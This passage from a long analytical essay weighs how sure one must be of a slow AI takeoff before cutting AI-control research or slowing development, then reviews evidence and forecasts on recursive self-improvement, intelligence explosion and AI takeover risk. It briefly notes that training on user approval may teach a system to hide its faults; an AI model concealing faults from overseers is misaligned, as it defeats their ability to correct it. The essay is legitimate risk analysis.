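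Jones's main example assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3 per cent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 per cent.

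He also works out when people should spend nothing, which is his counterpart to the break-even probability. He multiplies three numbers: the length of the period in years, the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove, and what people would pay to be rid of all of the removable risk, measured in years of output. If the product is below one, even the first dollar is wasted. In the main example it is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3, so spending nothing would be best only if the risk were less than about a third as large.

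That is a threshold for the total risk, whatever the speed of takeoff. To turn it into one for speed, suppose, purely for illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a slow takeoff has none. The total risk then falls below a third of 1 per cent once the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 3.3 per cent, so somebody would need to be nearly 97 per cent sure of a slow takeoff before cutting the whole budget. Even that may be too low a bar for cutting research, because in Jones's model the first 1 per cent of a year's output removes only about 0.7 per cent of the removable risk. If the first few hundred researchers could remove more risk than that for the money, somebody would need to be surer still before cutting their funding.

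Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, so Jones tried ten million combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the odds that spending would be a mistake, but they show that large stakes don't justify spending under every set of assumptions.

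One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). That is a budget for every kind of precaution across the whole country. A person could think it far too high and still not be nearly sure enough to give up a research programme that costs a small fraction of it.

### The price of slowing down

Slowing AI development has a bigger downside than doing research on the control problem, because people have to wait longer for whatever good AI would do. Bostrom makes this point against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who hold that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. He replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. Most people now alive have only a few decades left, the old and the gravely ill have much less, and superintelligence might save some of them.

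We can put an upper limit on the lives lost by delaying superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, each year of delay loses about 0.75 per cent as many lives as a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, that a slow takeoff has none, and that an extra year of preparation would cut the 30 per cent to 25. The delay then saves lives on balance only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 0.0075 divided by 0.05, or 15 per cent, so 85 per cent confidence in a slow takeoff would be enough to reject it. The true number of lives lost is surely lower, since no technology would end all deaths in its first year, but the 0.75 per cent leaves out the higher incomes that people would also have to wait for.

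People would lose far more by giving up advanced AI for good, and how much more depends on what they want from it. In slides from November 2025, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under log utility, a standard assumption, they should accept a 33 per cent risk. If extra consumption loses value faster, they should accept 2 per cent or less, because people who are already well off gain little from another television and would lose many good years. But if AI also halved death rates, they should accept about 25 per cent even in this second case.

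Someone who would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of extinction in order to have AI must think that giving it up is about 2 per cent as bad as extinction, so each of Jones's answers is also a value of C/L. If we assume the same invented risk of 30 per cent in a fast takeoff and none in a slow one, the thresholds for giving up AI are as follows.

| What people want from AI | C/L | Break-even probability | Confidence in slow takeoff needed to go ahead |
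|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, which they value little | 0.02 | 7% | 93% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | 0.25 | 83% | 17% |
| Faster growth, which they value highly | 0.33 | over 100% | none |

Two people who agree about takeoff speed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to build AI at all. For research at a ratio of 0.0001 or less, such a disagreement hardly matters.

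The formula also treats q as unaffected by the measure itself, which is reasonable for most research but wrong for a slowdown. With the figures above, the total risk falls by 0.3 percentage points for each point by which a slowdown lowers the probability of a fast takeoff. A one-year delay that lowered that probability by 2.5 points would offset its own downside through this effect alone. If unused computing power accumulated during the delay and raised the probability by 2.5 points instead, the downside would be twice as large as it first seemed.

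Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is so much safer that people should generally push towards one when they can affect the outcome. They also think research could make takeoff faster, because people who study recursive self-improvement to guard against it may draw attention to how powerful it is and so encourage somebody to build it.

### Where the next hour of research should go

A researcher who has decided to work on control still has to choose between problems that matter most in a fast takeoff and problems that matter most in a slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise aiming at fast takeoffs, because far less work will get done in them. That advice must stop being good if a fast takeoff is unlikely enough, since nobody should spend a career on a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance.

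Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives the mathematics for finding that point. He starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that control is equally likely to need between 100 and 1,000 years of one researcher's time, between 1,000 and 10,000, or between 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a one-in-three chance of success. In a related post, Cotton-Barratt gives the general rule that the expected benefit rises with the logarithm of the resources people devote to a problem. The value of one more hour is therefore inversely proportional to the total, so an hour added to 10,000 is worth a tenth as much as an hour added to 1,000.

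Suppose a slow takeoff would bring 100 times as much work on control as a fast one. If q is the probability of a fast takeoff, the value of an hour spent preparing for one is proportional to q, and the value of an hour spent preparing for a slow takeoff is proportional to (1 − q)/100. These are equal when q is 1/101, so the next hour should go to fast takeoff until its probability falls below about 1 per cent. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure of a slow takeoff would still do about five times as much good by spending that hour preparing for a fast one.

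This is consistent with Hanson's rule that people should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to probability. With these returns, the rule is exactly right for total effort. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 5 per cent, it should get 5 per cent of all the work that anyone will ever do. But it has to get that whole share now, while nearly all of the work on slow takeoff will come later, when people can see what they are dealing with. Today's hours should therefore go into fast takeoff.

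The 1/101 threshold depends heavily on the assumptions about how much more work a slow takeoff brings and how quickly returns fall. The next table varies both and shows how low the probability of a fast takeoff must be before the next hour of work should go to slow takeoff.

| Work in a slow takeoff, compared with a fast one | Value of an hour falls in proportion to total work | Value of an hour falls with the square root of total work |
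|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 9% | 24% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 9% |
| 300 times as much | 0.3% | 5% |

Cotton-Barratt warned that his results depended heavily on the logarithm. He used it to compare AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that, which is a different question from takeoff speed but has the same structure. He multiplied three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how relevant today's research would be to each, and how much more work the later problem would receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates. The middle ones were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes an hour spent on the early problem about three times as valuable as an hour spent on the later one. But the estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest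 gives 153.

He then tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, so the benefit of starting early keeps growing. On the middle estimates, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded only weakly that early AI should get more attention.

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world that survives is a good one. Forethought's research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed. But if we reduce the value of surviving a fast takeoff by a third, the 1/101 (about 1 per cent) rises only to about 1.5 per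 cent. This correction matters much less than whether a slow takeoff would really bring 100 times as much work.

A deeper problem with the logarithm came up in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article. The logarithm implies that an hour does the most good where hardly anybody is working. But for some problems the first hours achieve almost nothing, because success requires a certain amount of work and a fast takeoff would come long before anyone had done it. One more hour is then most useful when the total is already near that amount. The reply was that being confident of this would require very good evidence about the problem, and that nobody has such evidence about control.

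An example from another online discussion shows the danger of ignoring this possibility. Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 80 per cent. One plan works half the time if takeoff is slow and never if it is fast. Another works 5 per cent of the time in either case. Overall, the first plan has a 40 per cent chance of success and the second has a 5 per cent chance. The first is better until the probability of a fast takeoff reaches 90 per cent, even though it never works in the more dangerous case.

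This example is about choosing one plan for everybody, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider what one more person should do. The difference matters if others would carry out the first plan anyway during a slow takeoff. If starting on it today raises its chance of success only from 49 to 50 per cent, the early start adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance, because a slow takeoff has a probability of 80 per cent. Work that helps only in a fast takeoff, and adds 5 points there, adds 1 point overall, so it is slightly better. A researcher who trusts later people to carry out the first plan should therefore work on the second, although a government that controlled the whole effort should make sure that somebody carries out the first.

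Many researchers may find this hard to accept. Cotton-Barratt noted that when something with a 1 per cent chance doesn't happen, people look back and think the chance was really zero. It is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste. He guessed that this puts people off working on early scenarios more than it should.

### Which work has to come early

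Takeoff speed also affects which research is useful, because it affects who else will be doing it. In a fast takeoff, the danger may never look more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the work. They can try to solve control as an ordinary technical problem. In a slow takeoff, many parts of the problem will appear first in commercial products, and companies will assign far more people to them than the field has now. Early researchers can then do the most good by finding the parts that companies will miss, which requires predicting what will be obvious to other people, and when.

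Using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems is a good example. Companies will try simple versions of this even if nobody has written papers about it, because the systems will be available and checking by hand is slow. Early researchers can add an account of where the method stops working.

Companies might not fix the faults that matter, however, because they fix the ones customers notice. Training a system to give answers people like may also teach it to hide its faults. Facebook had a reason to change its news feed when users got tired of clickbait. It had less reason to change a feed that showed people only opinions they already agreed with, because those users were content. Critics eventually noticed the second problem, so faults that customers like don't always go unnoticed. But the faults to worry about are those nobody notices, and companies have no reason to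 look for them.

The 100 in the earlier calculation should therefore count only work on the problem the researcher is considering. If a slow takeoff brought 100 times as much work on visible faults but only five times as much on hidden ones, the threshold for hidden faults would be a one in six chance of a fast takeoff. Someone 90 per cent sure of a slow takeoff should then spend the next hour preparing for a fast one if they work on visible faults, but for a slow one if they work on hidden faults.

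In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord discussed the order in which people should do different kinds of work. He called the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see it, so somebody who spends a decade on it now may find that they chose the wrong danger or approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

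Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off:

- Choosing a direction. If a field is heading the wrong way, people save more effort by correcting it sooner.
- Improving skills and organisations. Somebody who needs a degree should get it at the start of a career, when there are more years left in which to use it.
- Bringing in more people and money. Ord thought that an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
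- Research in which each step depends on the one before. Adding people does little to speed it up, so it needs an early start, though Ord was least sure about this one and thought it might require only a few years.

He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on the first three and leave most of the specific research until afterwards. That is in tension with the advice he and Cotton-Barratt gave to aim research at fast takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper partly reconciles the two. Recruiting helps only if the recruits have time to do something, and only the people working now can deal with a danger that comes early.

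Ord's estimate for recruitment greatly raises the 1/101 threshold. If an hour of recruiting today produces a hundred hours of work in a slow takeoff, and each of those is worth a hundredth of an hour on fast takeoff, the two factors cancel, and recruiting for a slow takeoff is better than research on a fast one as soon as a slow takeoff is more likely than not. A hundred is probably too high for most recruiting. The Forethought note puts past growth in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most useful ways of doing good, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. Ten years of growth at 25 per cent multiplies resources by about nine, so recruiting would be better only if the probability of a fast takeoff were below about 8.5 per cent. With growth of 10 per cent a year, that threshold would be about 2.5 per cent.

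The case for leaving specific research until later was also stronger in 2014 than it is now. Ord relied on surveys in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he expected most of the danger to be 25 to 35 years away. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave even odds that AI capable of taking over the world, if it had the wrong goals, would arrive by 2038, and a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive within three years. People can foresee a danger twelve years away better than one thirty years away, and they have less time to recruit others.

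He now advises governments and academics to prepare for early AI more than its probability alone would suggest, because they will be least ready if it comes early. He says a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't just because experts also find it credible that it won't. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have made the opposite mistake and prepared only for an early arrival. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. In an example from the discussion of *Broad timelines*, a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter keeps 80 per cent of its expected value.

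Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he would like people to specialise, with some preparing for AI that arrives next year and others for AI that arrives after 2040. The Forethought note suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should lean towards the early case, because nobody could train replacements for them in time. It suggests that funders should lean towards the later case, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

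## How likely is a fast takeoff on the evidence of late 2026?

We can't use the break-even formula to estimate how probable a fast takeoff is. Most people who expect one base their argument on recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

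Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase, to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because new chips and factories take years, whereas a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once. They estimate that when AI reaches expert level at research, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computing power it has today, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

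A feedback loop doesn't necessarily lead to runaway progress. Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the existence of a loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Whether progress speeds up depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### When the loop accelerates

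*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) measures this balance with r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort put into it doubles. "Software" means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Its quality doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same system would.

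Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. To double software once more, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, because the researchers are the software. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

Progress accelerates if r is above one, because this ratio is then below one, and slows if r is below one, because each doubling then takes longer than the last. The next table applies the formula to a million-fold improvement (about twenty doublings) and assumes that the first doubling takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's example.

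| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 91 years |
| 0.9 | 108% | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 100% | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 8 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 63% | 2.7 months |

Small differences in r decide whether takeoff is fast or slow. But we can't treat r as constant over twenty doublings. Software can only do so much on a given set of chips, and r must fall to zero as researchers approach that limit. Researchers working at the same time also get in each other's way, which narrows the gap between fast and slow takeoffs. If this halves the effect of r on the length of each doubling, the time for twenty doublings rises from 8 months to 12 when r = 1.2, and falls from 91 years to about 10 when r = 0.7.

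Even a feedback loop that slows down over time can produce fast progress at first. With r at 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think AI already improves at roughly that rate from all causes, but in this case the systems improving could already do the work of expert researchers.

### What past research suggests about r

Nobody can observe r for AI researchers yet, so people estimate it from human researchers. The research group Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of computer-vision researchers with the fall in the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, it estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

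Eth and Davidson first raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers in the data got more computing power every year and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move r across 1.

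The second adjustment matters most. If growth in computing power caused half of past software progress, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 when the number of chips is held constant.

Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis of three subfields of AI, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on diminishing returns as favourable to an explosion but limited, and the evidence on computing power as mixed.

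### Chips, training runs and data

Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final system. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work that didn't feed directly into a released model. A million AI systems doing research with the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

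How serious this is depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, and that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop them sooner. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power was inconclusive.

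A related problem is that some improvements help only very large systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this gap is due to the algorithms themselves, progress on a fixed set of chips would slow. But the gap may exist because researchers had no reason to look for small-scale improvements while systems kept getting larger.

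Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and researchers cannot learn a run's result before it ends, however many of them there are. Developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they would fit into eight months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But a delay can change the answer here, because a takeoff spread over 20 months would no longer count as fast.

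Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. AI systems can partly make up for this in subjects where a computer can check their answers, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In biology they would often have to wait for laboratory results.

### Uneven progress

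AI might speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI finds ways to make one of them use almost none. Training now needs about half as much computing power, and further improvements to that process can reduce the total very little. Progress stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

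*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research assistant to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested something like this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By the time of the test, people had found 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the cost of the human work at about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed, and called this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, then tried to improve an already highly optimised version and contributed little. At METR's estimated rate, people might have added about 4 per cent for $10,000.

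One program's success at improving itself is also weak evidence about AI in general. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and tests the result, can get better at improving itself, but he says this alone does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

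Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. An AI that became superhuman at programming and mathematics but stayed mediocre at everything else would not complete a takeoff as defined here. It might still be hard to control, because it would be good at breaking into computers. It might also discover a learning method that works for everything.

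### Can intelligence replace experiments?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a more general reason to doubt fast takeoff. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, published it in November 2026. His paper treats intelligence as skill in choosing which idea to test next. With probability b, an agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction f of the ideas are any good, its chance of picking a good one is

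b + (1 − b)f

An ordinary agent might have b at 0.1 and a very intelligent one b at 0.9. If half the ideas are good, their chances are 55 and 95 per cent, so the intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is good, their chances are about 11 and 90 per cent, and the intelligent agent is more than eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because that is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

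Intelligence therefore helps most in "noisy" problems, where most ideas are useless. But in this model a more intelligent agent still has to test its ideas, and its tests take as long as anyone else's. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 9 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each test took 100. So an agent could have a large advantage over people and still progress slowly. Requiring permission for some steps reduced the advantage, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when tests were quick.

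The limit on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agent tests one idea at a time, from a list it has been given, and can't invent a more efficient test. Companies could run a million copies of an AI and test many ideas at once, at least where tests need only computers. Luuk accepts that purely digital subjects are an exception, and AI research is mostly digital. He counts a transition as fast if it takes from minutes to a couple of weeks. His argument is stronger against a new superintelligence mastering nanotechnology in a fortnight than against AI passing human ability within a year. The argument does apply to AI research wherever the only good test of an idea is a training run of several months.

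### What the companies report

By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also has an index of how much research and development its AI, Claude, completes with only high-level human supervision. This index rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

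The index measures who does the work, and Claude could take over much of the work without making research much faster. If the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74 per cent would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower if people spend much time checking what Claude did.

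Other figures have similar limitations:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code that each engineer adds per day. Code can get longer without getting better.
- In the same account, a model called Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
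- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) describes shows the median researcher's spending on such assistants rising from almost nothing a day in February to about $600 in late August. Both OpenAI figures measure what goes into research, not what comes out.

All of these series come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from using Claude at about fourfold, while technical workers surveyed by METR put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. Both figures are self-reported. When METR ran a controlled trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI made them slower.

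Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They judge that the gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how close. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens if the product of three numbers exceeds one:

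return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score, which makes the third number about 6.5. The feedback is therefore strong enough if a one-point rise in the score increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

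The actual gain seems to have been less than 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI has made them four times as productive, which would mean an average gain of about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the average gain was about 4 per cent a point. An average of 15 per cent would have required about a ninefold rise.

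This is some of the best evidence against an explosion being under way, but it is fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the average gain of 9 per cent would already exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began to use coding assistants heavily, which would raise the threshold.

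In a July note for METR (2026), two of the authors described the calculation as a very loose first draft. They listed many possible bottlenecks but did not think the evidence for any of them was overwhelming, and they said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Steady progress today would also not prove that the feedback is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a simple model that the loop can become strong enough to sustain itself before anybody sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without a self-sustaining loop, for example because companies are buying more chips. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the loop may sustain itself across the industry even when no single company could sustain it alone. Anyone who waits for visible acceleration before working on the control problem could therefore start after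 the loop is already sustaining itself.

### What the forecasters count as fast

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to forecast takeoff from measurable quantities. It covered spending on AI, better chips, better software and the period when AI can do only part of the research. Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could do a fifth of the cognitive work in the economy to AI that could do all of it, and his central estimate was around three years. Because this period starts well before human-level AI, the last part of it would be shorter than three years.

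His later work looks at what happens after AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold computing power constant and assume that nobody pauses to check that the systems are safe. They then run a simulation many times, drawing three numbers at random from ranges they consider plausible:

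- how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8;
- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, from a million-fold to ten-thousand-trillion-fold, or between 6 and 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

The results, rounded to one figure, are as follows.

| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
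|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect that adding a gain of that size to expert-level AI would produce systems much more capable than people in many broad fields. They think thirty years of progress in a single year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

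The 60 per cent estimate depends only partly on r. The company's research workforce becomes 900 times as large, but software progress becomes only eight times as fast in the median case, because experiments still have to share the same chips. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, overall progress becomes four times as fast. At that pace, three years of progress takes nine months even if the loop never accelerates. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires both a high r and a distant limit. So if r is below one, a sudden leap to vastly superhuman AI is much less likely, but takeoff could still take less than a year.

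The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a somewhat faster takeoff. In its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", AI takes about eight months to go from superhuman programming to superintelligent AI research, and about five more to become superintelligent at everything. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff faster than that. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the "AI 2027" forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which predicts both when AI will automate programming and what happens next.

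*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) reports the group's more recent estimate that, if nobody slows progress down, it would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan pairs this estimate with a growth curve on which AI research becomes ten times as fast over the period, not counting the effect of extra computing power. If we also suppose that computing power doubles every six months, and that research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples, the first half of the climb in ability takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three. The takeoff would be moderate measured over the whole period, but fast for people who noticed the danger only halfway through the climb.

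In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title indicates when the group expects takeoff to begin, but not how long it would last. On Eth and Davidson's reasoning, an early start makes a fast takeoff a little more likely, since r will have had less time to fall.

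### What other experts expect

These forecasts are not independent. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the September paper with Chan, and both Forethought papers draw on the same Epoch AI estimates. People outside this small group are also worth asking.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by AI Impacts. One argument in the survey was that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. About half of those asked about it thought it had at least an even chance of being broadly right. Five years is slow by the definition used here, but AI itself would probably have to improve much sooner than the rest of technology. The respondents also answered before AI could do much research.

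In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. One question was whether the growth rate of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median specialist gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The groups are too small for the gap between them to mean much. Tripled growth would also not itself be a takeoff, and because the question has a deadline, somebody who expects a very fast takeoff in 2035 would give a low answer.

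In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would start the loop, but someone could agree with Clark's estimate and still expect r to be below one.

### From forecasts to a probability

The probability of a fast takeoff implied by Davidson and Houlden's results depends on how much progress separates roughly human ability from ability far beyond it. If the gap is three years' worth of progress, they give a 40 per cent chance of crossing it in four months or less and a 60 per cent chance of crossing it in a year or less. If the gap is ten years' worth, the chances are 10 and 20 per cent.

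Their assumptions leave out any growth in computing power after AI takes over, which would make takeoff faster, and any intervention by governments, courts or nervous executives, which would make it slower. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote, and a company that saw its research accelerate out of control might choose to stop, or have to. If there is a one in four chance that people would prevent a fast takeoff, the estimated probability of a takeoff in four months or less falls from between 10 and 40 per cent to between 7.5 and 30 per cent.

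Some people would give a lower probability. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, about a year of progress at the recent rate. Hanson's "much less than one percent" was for foom, not for fast takeoff in general. By contrast, Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could take "months or years, or days or seconds", and Bostrom thought days or weeks plausible. Neither had seen modern AI systems when he wrote, and the recent models give little support to a takeoff in days or seconds.

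Informed people therefore disagree by a factor of about ten. Those who expect chips and slow experiments to hold research back can reasonably put the probability of a takeoff lasting months or less at around 5 per cent, while those who expect the loop to accelerate can put it at 50 per cent or more. The published modelling mostly supports a probability between 10 and 40 per cent.

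## Can anyone be 95 or 99 per cent sure that takeoff will be slow?

Someone who expects limited chips and slow experiments to hold back AI research might be 95 per cent sure that takeoff will be slow. On the invented figures used earlier, that is enough to oppose a costly slowdown of AI development, but cancelling a small research programme requires 99.5 per cent confidence. Going from 95 to 99.5 per cent means cutting the chance of being wrong from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which requires much better arguments.

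### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Anyone who uses the figure also has to allow for argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself flawed. For takeoff, the full probability is

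P(fast) = P(fast | sound) × P(sound) + P(fast | flawed) × P(flawed)

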